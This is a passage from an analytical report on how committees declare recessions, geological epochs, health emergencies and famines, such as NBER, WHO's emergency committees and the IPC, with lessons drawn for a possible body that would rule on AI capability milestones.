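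The euro area committee explains itself more fully than the US committee in two ways. Since October 2013 it has published its findings after every meeting, including those where it decides nothing. It has also published an estimate of how likely its decision is to last. When it declared in November 2012 that activity had peaked in the third quarter of 2011, it used the size of past data revisions to estimate a 75% chance that it would still choose that peak three years later, according to Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2012). Publishing that estimate makes a later correction less embarrassing because readers already know the date might change.

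In October 2012, a month before the same ruling, the committee dropped its requirement that a turning point show up in most euro-area countries. It then announced a peak that Germany, the area's largest economy, did not share. Its published reasons for the change were that the countries had become too different from one another and that policymakers use figures for the whole area. Those reasons are reasonable, and the peak might have met the old requirement anyway. But a committee whose rulings had financial consequences would struggle to defend changing a criterion so close to a decision.

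### A critique from inside the US committee

Christina and David Romer rejoined the US committee after her time in government. Their 2019 paper is unusually critical for work by two sitting members. They call the definition of a recession "quite vague". The definition doesn't specify how large a decline must be to count as significant, how widely it must spread or how long "more than a few months" is.

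The NBER has also applied different tests over time. Its researchers set the dates before 1927 largely from written accounts of business conditions, and often used data with the long-run trend removed. Later researchers used unemployment and some figures not adjusted for inflation, neither of which the current committee relies on. Romer and Romer recommend re-examining every date since 1929, and either revising earlier dates or presenting them separately.

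Their largest proposal is to define a recession as a large, rapid rise in slack, the gap between what an economy could produce and what it does. In a country with little long-run growth, output will sometimes dip without anything going wrong. Japan had four possible recessions between 2012 and 2018 if falling output is the criterion, yet its unemployment rate fell steadily. The proposal could also remove a recession from US history. Output fell by more than 12% from 1945 to 1946 as the war economy shut down, but unemployment rose only from 1.1% to 4.0%, partly because many women left the workforce.

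They also want rough numerical guidelines for words such as "significant", with room for judgement in unusual cases. NBER has not adopted the main proposals. Its procedure, as revised in October 2025, still defines a recession by declining activity and gives the series no fixed weights.

Romer and Romer do argue that recessions are real. They fitted a model to US growth since 1947 that assumed only that the economy switches between two states with different average growth rates. The two rates could have come out nearly equal, but in one state output grew by 3.9% a year, and in the other, which covered 14% of the time, it shrank by 1.6% a year. The second state closely matched NBER's recessions. A statistician who had never heard of recessions would therefore have found roughly the same ones, though they might have disagreed with the committee about the month when some began.

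### Authority without consequences

In 2010 Frankel wrote that the importance investors, workers and consumers should attach to the committee's latest announcement was "probably none." That may be one reason its rulings attract so little resistance.

An episode in 2004 shows how easily the losing side can use a different date without fighting the committee's decision. The committee had dated the last peak to March 2001, two months after George W. Bush became president. New data suggested an earlier date, and the committee considered moving the peak to as early as November 2000, when Bill Clinton was still president. NBER's spokeswoman told Gongloff that politics had nothing to do with it. The committee kept March, but the White House's *Economic Report of the President* (2004) used the last quarter of 2000 in its own analysis.

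Congress has generally tied economic triggers to statistics. The 1985 deficit law based its recession clause on GDP growth, and extended unemployment benefits depend on unemployment rates. If either depended on the recession-dating committee, people without work would have good reason to object to a 12-month lag, and the party in power would care more about who the committee's members were.

The lack of consequences can't fully explain NBER's authority, because plenty of economists publish equally harmless opinions about recessions without becoming the accepted source. NBER had been studying business cycles for four decades when the Commerce Department began printing NBER's dates in 1961. Romer and Romer know of no rival set of modern US dates that attracts much attention, and they argue that having one arbiter stops people from picking dates that suit their own agendas. According to Econbrowser,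 a government agency dates Japan's recessions but an association of economists dates France's, so an arbiter doesn't seem to need government status.

The 2022 dispute also shows that people will fight over the word "recession" even when no payment depends on it. The absence of payments tied to the committee's rulings has probably mattered most by letting it work slowly. It also means nobody has seen how the committee's reputation would hold up if its rulings did trigger payments.

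### The vote on the Anthropocene

Geologists faced a harder dating problem when they considered whether human activity had begun a new epoch, the Anthropocene. The International Commission on Stratigraphy maintains the official geological timescale. To add an epoch, it needs a boundary that geologists can recognise in deposits around the world, normally defined at a single reference site.

In 2009, a working group began studying whether to recognize the Anthropocene as a geological epoch. It eventually proposed that the epoch began in 1952 and chose Crawford Lake in Canada as the reference site, because mud at the bottom of the lake records a sharp rise in plutonium from hydrogen bomb tests. The proposal needed 60% of the votes in a subcommission to advance. In March 2024, the subcommission rejected it by 12 votes to 4, with some members abstaining.

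The opponents didn't deny that people had transformed the planet, but many objected that a start in 1952 left out farming, colonisation and the Industrial Revolution. Some preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, like the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago. This is a looser category, because an event can begin at different times in different places and needs no official boundary.

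The subcommission's chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, and a vice-chair, Martin Head, asked for the vote to be annulled. They argued that it had broken the commission's statutes, partly because some members had served too long to be eligible to vote. Zalasiewicz had previously led the working group that developed the proposal, so he was not neutral. The International Union of Geological Sciences, the parent body, upheld the result later that month. Checking members' eligibility before the ballot would have removed one of the losing side's main complaints.

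The plutonium was about as clear an indicator as a geologist could hope for, but it could not settle the argument because the voters disagreed about whether the change it marked was the one that mattered. Recession dating usually avoids this problem because people mostly agree that a recession took place. They therefore tolerate the choice of a single month for the peak, which Romer and Romer concede can be close to arbitrary.

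### What carries over to AI

Some researchers argue that people will recognise AGI only in retrospect. If they are right, a committee like NBER's would be a good way to date its arrival for historians and forecasters, but a poor way to control a dangerous capability. A seven-month lag is short for economic history, but a developer can release a model and its successor in that time.

An AI body could use a simple rule like Sahm's to trigger extra testing, then have a committee take longer over the final ruling. The body would have to call the first signal provisional, or every false alarm would damage its reputation.

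Romer and Romer's two-state model also suggests a check to run before appointing a committee. Researchers could give a statistician data on many AI systems, without mentioning the proposed milestone, and see whether the systems fall into two distinct groups. If they do, the committee would have a real division to identify. If ability rises smoothly, people should expect an argument over where to draw the line, like the one over 1952.

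Two of the US committee's advantages will be hard to reproduce. Most of its data comes from government statisticians, who gain nothing from a recession, and the committee has had six recessions in which to earn trust.

If developers keep copies of their old models, an AI body could test them again years later with better methods, whereas a recession committee can't rerun the economy of 2008. A body that intends to date milestones in retrospect should therefore require developers to preserve their models and give it access to them.

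## Declaring international health emergencies

The committee that dates US recessions can wait because little depends on its timing. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, has to decide whether to declare an emergency while a disease is still spreading, and governments may close their borders in response to a declaration. WHO's Director-General declared a *public health emergency of international concern* eight times between 2009 and 2024, and again in May 2026.

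### How WHO reaches a ruling

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 states. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak showed that the old rules were outdated. To count as an emergency, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the international spread of disease, and "potentially require a coordinated international response". The regulations set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria, such as a count of cases or countries.

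The process usually begins with the country where the outbreak is. Its government asks whether the effect on health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

If the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way, he consults the affected country's government. He also picks outside experts from a standing roster to form an Emergency Committee for that outbreak. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. The government can put its case to the committee but can't postpone the meeting. The committee only advises, and the Director-General alone decides whether to declare an emergency.

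The WHO Director-General must consider the risk of interference with international traffic as well as the risk to health. Assessing the traffic risk partly means predicting how other governments will react, so under the International Health Regulations the decision to declare an emergency depends partly on the expected response.

Once he declares an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, on matters such as screening travellers. They are not binding, and they lapse after three months unless he renews them, according to the amended rules in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). A declaration also lets WHO share information that the affected government gave it in confidence. The Director-General ends the emergency by the same procedure when the event no longer meets the definition. WHO declared an emergency over polio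 in May 2014 and was still maintaining it ten years later, even though the definition requires an extraordinary event.

### Seven declarations

| Outbreak | First reported, detected or confirmed | Declared | Time between | Emergency ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | About 1 week | 10 August 2010 |
| Ebola, West Africa | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 4.5 months | 29 March 2016 |
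| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 11.5 months | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 1 month | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox | May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 2.5 months | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, new variant | September 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 11 months | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | Still in force in November 2026 |

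These intervals are longer than the true lags because an outbreak doesn't yet meet the criteria on the day someone reports it. Nobody can say exactly when each outbreak met the criteria.

For the first declaration, over H1N1, the committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of WHO's decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency the same day, though the committee had acknowledged gaps in what it knew about the virus.

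In 2014 WHO was much slower. The first patient in the West African Ebola epidemic, a two-year-old boy in Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. By the time WHO declared an emergency in August 2014, the virus had spread to several neighbouring countries. It eventually killed more than 11,000 people. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, later reviews were unanimously critical, and some held that better preparation and a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of the deaths. But that judgement covers the whole response, of which the late declaration was only one part.

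The next Ebola emergency took even longer to declare. The committee declined to recommend a declaration over the outbreak in eastern Congo in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, even though by the June meeting the virus had crossed into Uganda and the committee accepted that this was international spread. It recommended a declaration in July, only after a case within Congo, in Goma, a city of two million people on the Rwandan border.

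The COVID-19 committee had 15 members, including Jee, who described its work in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020). When it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were split roughly evenly, the chair told reporters. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency. Villarreal (2022) notes that the committee asked the Chinese authorities for more data. By the time it met again on 30 January, confirmed cases had risen from about 600 to almost 8,000, and it recommended a declaration.

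The first open disagreement between a committee and a Director-General was over mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. In June 2022 the committee advised against a declaration, by 11 to 3. After it met again in July, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told reporters that nine members were against and six in favour, but he declared an emergency anyway. He broke no rule, because the tallies recorded members' opinions and were not binding. When a new variant spread in Central Africa two years later, the committee unanimously backed a declaration. The Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency, had declared a continental emergency the day before.

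In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared an international emergency before any committee had met. Two days earlier, Congo and Uganda had confirmed outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Congo's Ituri province, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the real outbreak was much larger. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

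It is debatable whether the regulations were meant to be applied in this order. Under one paragraph, the Director-General seeks the committee's views on temporary recommendations once the affected governments agree that there is an emergency. Another lists the committee's advice among the things to consider before deciding that there is one. Moving quickly also led to a small error. The statement originally reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, but WHO corrected this the same day after a second test came back negative. The declaration stood because it didn't depend on that case.

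### Do the committees apply the criteria?

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examined 66 committee statements and found that many didn't explain which criteria an outbreak had met. A later study, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, extended the analysis to 101 statements on ten outbreaks up to November 2023 and also found inconsistency.

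The committee for MERS, a respiratory disease that emerged in the Middle East, advised against declaring an emergency partly because nobody had established sustained spread between people. At its first meeting, the COVID-19 committee advised against declaring one even though the virus was spreading between people. The Zika committee gave gaps in knowledge as a reason to declare an emergency in 2016, while the COVID-19 committee wanted more data first.

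The Ebola refusals are harder to defend. The committee explained one of them by saying that the outbreak was extraordinary and might spread internationally, but that formal recommendations would not improve the response. Whether a declaration would help is not a criterion in the regulations. The event need only potentially require a coordinated response, and an outbreak that already had one surely qualified. When the committee changed its mind, it said that the world needed to take notice, which is another reason that isn't in the regulations.

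Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) makes a similar legal complaint about COVID-19, arguing that WHO and its advisers failed to interpret and apply the criteria properly. If committee members decide by predicting the effects of a declaration, governments can't tell from a refusal whether the outbreak is mild or the committee merely thinks an alarm would be unhelpful. This problem remains even if, as a defender of the committees could argue, experts should care more about stopping an epidemic than about parsing a definition.

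Both studies examined published statements, which may leave out reasons members discussed privately. In the later study, one researcher did the initial coding. The statements have since improved. They averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and have averaged 2,992 since. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria explicitly, which may have made it easier for outsiders to see what Tedros was overruling. The committee had pointed to the small number of severe cases, while he concluded that the outbreak met every criterion.

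### The secret committee of 2009

The H1N1 emergency caused the worst dispute over conflicts of interest. At the time, WHO also ranked influenza outbreaks on a six-phase scale, with phase 6 meaning a pandemic, and the emergency committee advised on when to raise the phase. Some governments had already signed contracts for drug companies to supply vaccine once WHO declared phase 6. When Chan declared it on 11 June 2009, she also triggered large vaccine orders.

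The virus turned out to be mild for most people, and governments were left with vaccine they didn't need. Critics noticed that a few weeks before the announcement, WHO had removed a reference to enormous numbers of deaths from a description of pandemics on its website. They suspected it had loosened its criteria to benefit the pharmaceutical industry. WHO replied that its formal phases had always depended on how far a virus had spread, not how severe it was.

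Outsiders couldn't check the committee members for conflicts of interest because WHO kept all their names secret except the chair's. WHO said this protected them from pressure. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from companies that made influenza drugs and vaccines. WHO had not published those ties alongside the guidance. WHO named the committee members that August, when the emergency ended, and its list showed that several had links to the industry.

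WHO had also asked a group of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, to review its handling of the pandemic. The group reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO's secrecy, its weak procedures for managing conflicts of interest and its lack of a consistent measure of severity.

The Fineberg review is reasonably good evidence that nobody paid to secure the declaration, but it came out two years later, when many people had made up their minds. WHO could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the members' names and interests at the start, even if that had exposed them to some lobbying.

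WHO now names the members of its emergency committees and publishes summaries of their declared interests. Since COVID-19, the committees' statements have regularly mentioned ethics rules and conflicts of interest. In 2024, governments adopted amendments that put part of this into law by requiring the Director-General to tell every state who sits on the committee and what evidence supports the recommendations.

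### What governments do with the advice

Governments often ignore WHO's advice on travel. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, looked up the entry rules of almost every country in March and April 2015, after WHO had advised against general travel bans. Of the 187 countries with usable information, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola and 15 imposed other serious restrictions, for a total of 31%. Bans were common in Africa and the Americas, but only one of 53 European countries had one.

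Some of the restrictions were also poorly designed. Afghanistan required a medical certificate showing that a visitor didn't have Ebola. Someone with the virus can feel well for up to 21 days, and a test may miss it until the third day of symptoms, so an infected traveller could have obtained a valid certificate.

The regulations allow countries to take stricter measures than WHO advises if no less restrictive measure would protect them equally well, so a departure from the advice isn't always a breach. But there is no penalty for a breach, and WHO relies on peer pressure and the prospect of embarrassment.

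In February 2020, during the COVID-19 outbreak, Seif Al-Abri, who ran disease control in Oman, told a government committee that WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China, as Eaton and Humphreys (2020) report in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*. By 3 April, 96 countries had some kind of border measure, according to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*. Some of those measures may have been sensible, but they show that a government can accept WHO's determination without accepting its advice.

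### Does fear of bans delay declarations?

A common explanation for late declarations is that WHO and its committees worry that travel and trade bans would hurt the affected country's economy. The best evidence comes from Congo. After the committee declined to declare an emergency in June 2019, its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that a declaration had little to offer and might bring restrictions that would harm the country's economy. There is also some evidence from 2014. In internal emails from that June, later published by the Associated Press, WHO officials described a declaration as a last resort and worried that the affected countries would see it as hostile.

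The evidence that fear of bans delayed a declaration is weaker for COVID-19. The committee first advised against declaring an emergency, citing missing data and the all-or-nothing nature of the decision, and reversed its advice within a week. Members may also have been thinking about bans, but the delay alone doesn't prove it. WHO also declared emergencies within about a week in 2009 and within two days in 2026, when the affected countries had just as much trade to lose. Fear of bans probably delayed some declarations, but it can't be a general explanation for delays.

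It is also unclear whether declarations cause the bans. Rhymer and Speare recorded the rules in force months after the Ebola declaration and did not compare them with the rules before it. Australia announced its visa restrictions 11 weeks after the declaration but only weeks after Ebola patients appeared in the United States and Spain, so news of those cases may have influenced the decision more. A study comparing the date of every ban with the dates of the declaration and the first cases abroad would be more informative.

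Fear of restrictions may do more damage before WHO becomes involved. Under the International Health Regulations, countries agree to report outbreaks early, and others agree not to impose needless restrictions in return. A government that expects needless restrictions anyway has a reason to keep quiet about the first cases. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model is in a similar position, because it has the earliest evidence and would lose sales if others overreacted.

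### More than one level of alert

In January 2020, some members of the COVID-19 committee objected to the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration, which gave them no option between calling the outbreak an international emergency and not calling it one.

Weighing the harm of a missed epidemic against that of a false alarm shows why several alert levels can be better than one. Suppose one alert asks hospitals to prepare, which is cheap, so a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A second alert asks governments to take drastic measures, for which the two errors are equally bad. The first is worth issuing above a 10% chance of a serious epidemic and the second above 50%. If experts put the chance at 30%, they can issue only the first. With a single alert for both purposes, they would have to either leave hospitals unprepared or ask for drastic measures too early.

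The 2024 amendments, in force for most countries since September 2025, added a second level called a *pandemic emergency*. To qualify, an outbreak of a communicable disease must first be an international emergency, and it must also meet four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
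- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society

The Director-General uses the same procedure to decide on both levels of emergency. In May 2026 Tedros ruled that the Ebola epidemic was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency, and he ruled the same way in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

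The doubters of January 2020 seem to have wanted a level below the old one, but the new level is above it. Governments considered an "early action alert" for events short of an emergency and rejected it. A committee facing the same evidence today would still have to decide yes or no on the old level. It might find yes easier, because the word "emergency" no longer means the worst case. The quick declaration of 2026 is consistent with this, but one case is weak evidence.

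More levels also mean more boundaries to argue over. The old influenza scale had six phases, and on 25 April 2009 the committee backed declaring an emergency while leaving the scale at phase 3, which implied that the virus was not yet spreading steadily between people. The Fineberg review called the phases needlessly complex. The phases also measured only how far a virus had spread, so a mild virus could reach the top phase, which triggered the vaccine contracts. Extra levels help only if each one means something different for the people who must act on it.

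Eleven countries, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, have rejected the 2024 amendments, although seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. If WHO declared a pandemic emergency now, it would use a category that those countries have not accepted.

### Judging a declaration afterwards

WHO declared the Bundibugyo epidemic an international health emergency within two days. By 17 November 2026 the epidemic had caused 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO took almost a year to declare an emergency in the earlier outbreak in eastern Congo, which ended with about 3,500 cases.

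The 2026 figures show that a fast declaration isn't enough to stop an epidemic, but they don't justify slower declarations, because nobody can observe how many people would have died if WHO had waited. Responders in the earlier outbreak had an effective vaccine, while there was no approved vaccine for Bundibugyo virus, which had probably also spread widely before anyone confirmed it.

Comparing declared outbreaks with undeclared ones is an unreliable way to judge WHO's declarations, because WHO tends to declare the outbreaks that already look worst. MERS never became a pandemic, so the decision not to declare an emergency looks wise, but WHO may equally have made a bad decision and been lucky. When WHO declares an emergency and no disaster follows, it is just as hard to tell whether the alarm was false or the response worked. An AI body would face the same problem if it declared a model dangerous,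 the developer restricted the model, and no attack took place.

Some of a committee's beliefs can be checked against later events. In January 2020, each member of WHO's emergency committee could have written down the probability that the new coronavirus would be spreading in at least ten countries within a month. Declaring an emergency might have changed the outcome slightly, but WHO would have learned which members were overconfident and whether its committees tend to underestimate outbreaks. WHO's published statements contain almost nothing that could be scored this way.

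## Declaring famine when access to data is refused

Health emergency declarations often begin with a government reporting its own outbreak. Famine analysts more often work in wars, where an army accused of starving people may also control the roads to them. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the main body that classifies famines, has therefore had to decide how much it can conclude from incomplete data.

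### Three thresholds and two rounds of review

The IPC is a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and others, formed in 2004. It sorts areas into five phases of food insecurity, of which the fifth is famine. An area is in famine when it meets three criteria, as FEWS NET (2024), a famine-warning network set up by the US government, explains:

- at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food
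- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease

In a city of 100,000 people, the third criterion means 20 deaths a day.

The IPC also grades the evidence. *Famine with solid evidence* requires clear and compelling evidence on all three criteria, according to Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025). *Famine with reasonable evidence* requires clear evidence that an area has passed two of the thresholds, and enough other information for analysts to reasonably assume it has passed the third. The IPC added this second category, originally called "Famine Likely", in 2019. IPC's *New guidelines to enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis* explains that insecurity, legal obstacles and logistics had often kept data collectors away.

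A national working group, usually led by government officials, normally does the first analysis. Its members have to agree, which could give a government a veto. But if they can't agree on whether there is a famine, the case can go to the Famine Review Committee, a small group of outside experts. The IPC's central office or one of its global partners can also request a review.

Committee members cannot have taken part in the analysis they review. But they are not completely separate from the IPC, because the IPC's central office chairs the committee and provides its staff. Several IPC partners also raise money to feed people, so a government that dislikes a finding can accuse them of profiting from alarm.

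### One classification, step by step

The analysts struggled to agree on a classification and asked for a review on 4 August 2025. Eighteen days later, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) published its ruling that there was a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City and was then home to about 45% of the Gaza Strip's 2.1 million people.

*Food.* Interviewers telephoned 504 households in the governorate in July, and 36% reported very severe hunger, well above the 20% threshold. This was a direct measurement, although it relied on what people told the interviewers.

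The 30% threshold for malnutrition applies when surveyors compare children's weight with their height. Fighting and restrictions on access had prevented such a survey. Health workers had instead measured children's upper arms at clinics, feeding programmes and vaccination sites, and the IPC's threshold for that method is 15%. The governorate had passed 15% by the end of July, and the rate was doubling about every four weeks. The children weren't a random sample. The committee thought the figure was probably too low because many of them were receiving food supplements. However, sick children may also be more likely to visit a clinic, which would raise the figure.

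The committee inferred that deaths had passed the famine threshold, which was roughly 190 a day for the governorate's population of about 945,000. Gaza's health ministry was attributing about six deaths a day to malnutrition across the whole Strip. The committee argued that this was a small fraction of the true number, because many people died at home and doctors recorded some malnourished patients as dying of their wounds. A household survey had found about twice as many deaths as the ministry reported, but it ended in January 2025, and no survey properly covered the relevant six weeks.

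Doubling the count would not close a gap of more than thirtyfold. The ministry's count left out deaths from disease that malnutrition had made worse, so the real gap was smaller, but nobody knew by how much. The committee relied on expert judgement that deaths were following the steep rise in malnutrition. That inference was plausible, but the finding on deaths was by far the weakest of the three.

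The committee required evidence of more than hunger to declare famine. In Deir al-Balah, further south, 33% of households reported very severe hunger, but malnutrition was 9% by arm measurement, so the committee ruled that famine had not yet begun there.

### Three governments that rejected the findings

War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. In June 2021 the IPC estimated that about 350,000 people in and around the region were in Phase 5. The phase can apply to individual households, so this did not mean a whole area was in famine. Mark Lowcock, then the UN's humanitarian chief, nevertheless said there was famine in Tigray. The Ethiopian government denied that food shortages were that severe, said it was delivering aid, and refused to endorse the analysis.

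The IPC published its figures anyway and noted the government's refusal. The Famine Review Committee warned of a risk of famine but didn't classify any area as in famine. A blockade that summer made it even harder to collect data. The IPC never classified a famine in Tigray, but that is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

In Sudan, the committee ruled in August 2024 that there was famine in Zamzam, a camp near the besieged city of El Fasher. It found that malnutrition and deaths had passed their thresholds, according to Middle East Eye's *Sudan*, so food was the criterion with the least direct evidence in this case. The malnutrition data was from January, as ABC News' *Famine conditions in Sudan's North Darfur are likely to continue through October* reports. Its age was a reasonable concern, but at least 150,000 more people had since fled to the camp, and restrictions on aid made a recovery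 unlikely.

Sudan's government denied that there was a famine. In December 2024 it suspended its participation in the IPC, complaining that a forthcoming report lacked recent malnutrition data and ignored a good harvest. It also doubted that the IPC could collect reliable data in territory held by its enemy, the Rapid Support Forces. The next day the IPC published the report, which classified five areas as in famine. The IPC has since used its own international team for Sudan. For the May 2026 analysis, 25 experts worked remotely, according to the IPC's *SUDAN* (2026).

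Israel, which controlled what entered Gaza, rejected the August 2025 ruling at once. It accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for this one report and of ignoring the criterion on deaths. In September, COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025) that the IPC's formal reply of 30 August had only introduced new problems.

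The accusation about the threshold was wrong. The 15% threshold for arm measurements had been in the IPC's manual since 2019, and analysts had used it in South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024. The IPC Famine Review Committee also cited a comparison of surveys from the Middle East in which rates based on weight-for-height were about 1.9 times as high as rates based on arm measurements, so 15% by arm measurement is equivalent to about 28% by weight-for-height. A narrower criticism would have been fair, because the committee accepts that an arm-measurement rate above 15% can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5, and that analysts have to use other evidence to decide which.

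Israel's objection about deaths was stronger. The committee replied that missing data didn't mean that no one had died, which is true but doesn't establish that there were 190 deaths a day.

The committee does not appear to have been eager to find a famine in Gaza. It had reviewed the territory four times since December 2023 without classifying a famine. According to World Peace Foundation (2024), it also rejected a FEWS NET analysis of northern Gaza in a separate 2024 review because the evidence was too uncertain.

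Some experts think the criterion on deaths is too strict for places like Gaza. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* reports their argument that the IPC designed its thresholds for rural Africa, and that using them in cities and middle-income countries leaves mass starvation unclassified until too late. The experts suggest looking at earlier signs, such as falling birth weights. A declaration is also meant to prevent deaths, so a body that insists on counting them first will always act too late to prevent some of them.

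### Rulings since Gaza

In November 2025 the IPC announced famine in two besieged Sudanese towns, El Fasher and Kadugli. By May 2026 it no longer classified any part of Sudan as in famine. It attributed the improvement in the two towns largely to starving people leaving for places with somewhat more food. It listed 14 areas at risk of famine, meaning that famine there was a realistic possibility but not necessarily the most likely outcome. It could make projections from June onwards for only 56 of the 195 areas it covered, because it lacked data on the rest.

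By October 2026, child malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur, according to IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*. In Somalia, the risk of famine around the town of Baidoa had receded by November, according to IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026). In South Sudan, parts of two states still faced a credible risk of famine in December.

### What a declaration changes

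No treaty requires anyone to act when the IPC classifies a famine, whereas a WHO emergency obliges the Director-General to issue recommendations. International law forbids armies to starve civilians as a method of war, whether or not there is a famine. Courts can still use the IPC's findings. In March 2024 the International Court of Justice cited an IPC report on Gaza when it ordered Israel to ensure that aid got through, although the IPC had projected a famine but not yet classified one.

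It is hard to tell whether declarations bring more aid. Two weeks after the Zamzam ruling, Sudan's government reopened an important border crossing from Chad, but the United States was convening peace talks at the same time, so the ruling may not have been the reason. The Rapid Support Forces captured Zamzam camp the following April.

The committee reported that earlier reviews and alerts on Gaza had repeatedly led to restrictions on aid being partly eased, but that the restrictions returned once international attention moved elsewhere. Israel went ahead with its offensive in Gaza City after the August ruling. A ceasefire began in October after US-led negotiations, and in December the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine. The ruling may have added to the pressure for a ceasefire, but nobody has isolated its effect.

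UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that early warnings work. He points to 2017, when several countries were at risk of famine, donors responded and lives were saved (allAfrica, *East Africa*, 2026). But in December 2026 the appeals for Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan were less than half funded, despite repeated warnings. In *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026), an official says that aid to the five countries with the worst hunger fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025, and that the cuts were also making it harder to collect data.

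A Phase 5 classification may matter more as money runs short. In South Sudan, agencies have been giving aid almost only to people already in Phase 5, according to Xinhua's *UN agencies warn South Sudan funding shortfall pushes millions toward acute hunger* (2026). People in Phase 4 then have to get worse before they get help, and if no classification is made, they can miss out on food aid.

### A rule for missing data

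The committee was able to declare famine in Zamzam and Gaza Governorate because it had the option of ruling on reasonable evidence. That option didn't help places with even less data.

| Area and date of announcement | Direct evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zamzam, August 2024 | Malnutrition and deaths | Famine |
| Gaza Governorate, August 2025 | Food and malnutrition | Famine |
| North Gaza, August 2025 | Food, from 94 interviews | No classification |
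| Dilling, Sudan, November 2025 | Too little to classify | No classification |
| Um Baru, Sudan, February 2026 | Malnutrition, at 52.9% | Alert, but no classification |

The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse. The IPC's *SUDAN* likewise estimated that Dilling was in much the same state as Kadugli, where the IPC had found famine. The IPC said it lacked the data to classify either North Gaza or Dilling. An army that wants to avoid a famine ruling therefore has a reason to keep surveyors out thoroughly, because the committee can infer the third criterion if enough surveyors get in to measure the other two.

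One remedy is to treat a refusal as evidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance of famine in a besieged town. They also think the besieging army would refuse a survey 60% of the time if there were a famine, but only 20% of the time if there weren't. A refusal then raises the probability of famine to 56%. If heavy fighting would have kept surveyors out in either case, the lack of a survey doesn't change the probability. The body therefore has to establish why the data is missing, and it would be wrong to presume famine in every place that is too dangerous to visit.

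A body that judges AI systems would need a similar rule, because a developer can refuse access to a model and may be able to redact an assessor's findings. If the body could rule only on a complete set of test results, a developer could block any ruling by withholding a single result. The body could announce in advance which evidence it needs, what it may infer from partial evidence, and what it will presume if a developer refuses access without a good reason. Protecting trade secrets might be a good reason to demand confidentiality, but not to refuse all testing.

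This presumption would sometimes produce a false declaration, but the developer could correct it by allowing the test. Outsiders have no comparable way to correct a missed declaration when the developer holds the evidence.

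## Ruling on whether a contract or a bet has been triggered

An IPC famine finding does not require anyone to pay, but when a committee finds that a large borrower has defaulted, billions of dollars can change hands within weeks. Some of the firms on the committee may be paying or collecting that money.

In a credit default swap, the buyer pays the seller a regular fee, and the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a named borrower suffers a *credit event*, such as bankruptcy, a missed payment or a forced restructuring of its debts. It works like insurance, except that the buyer need not have lent the borrower anything.

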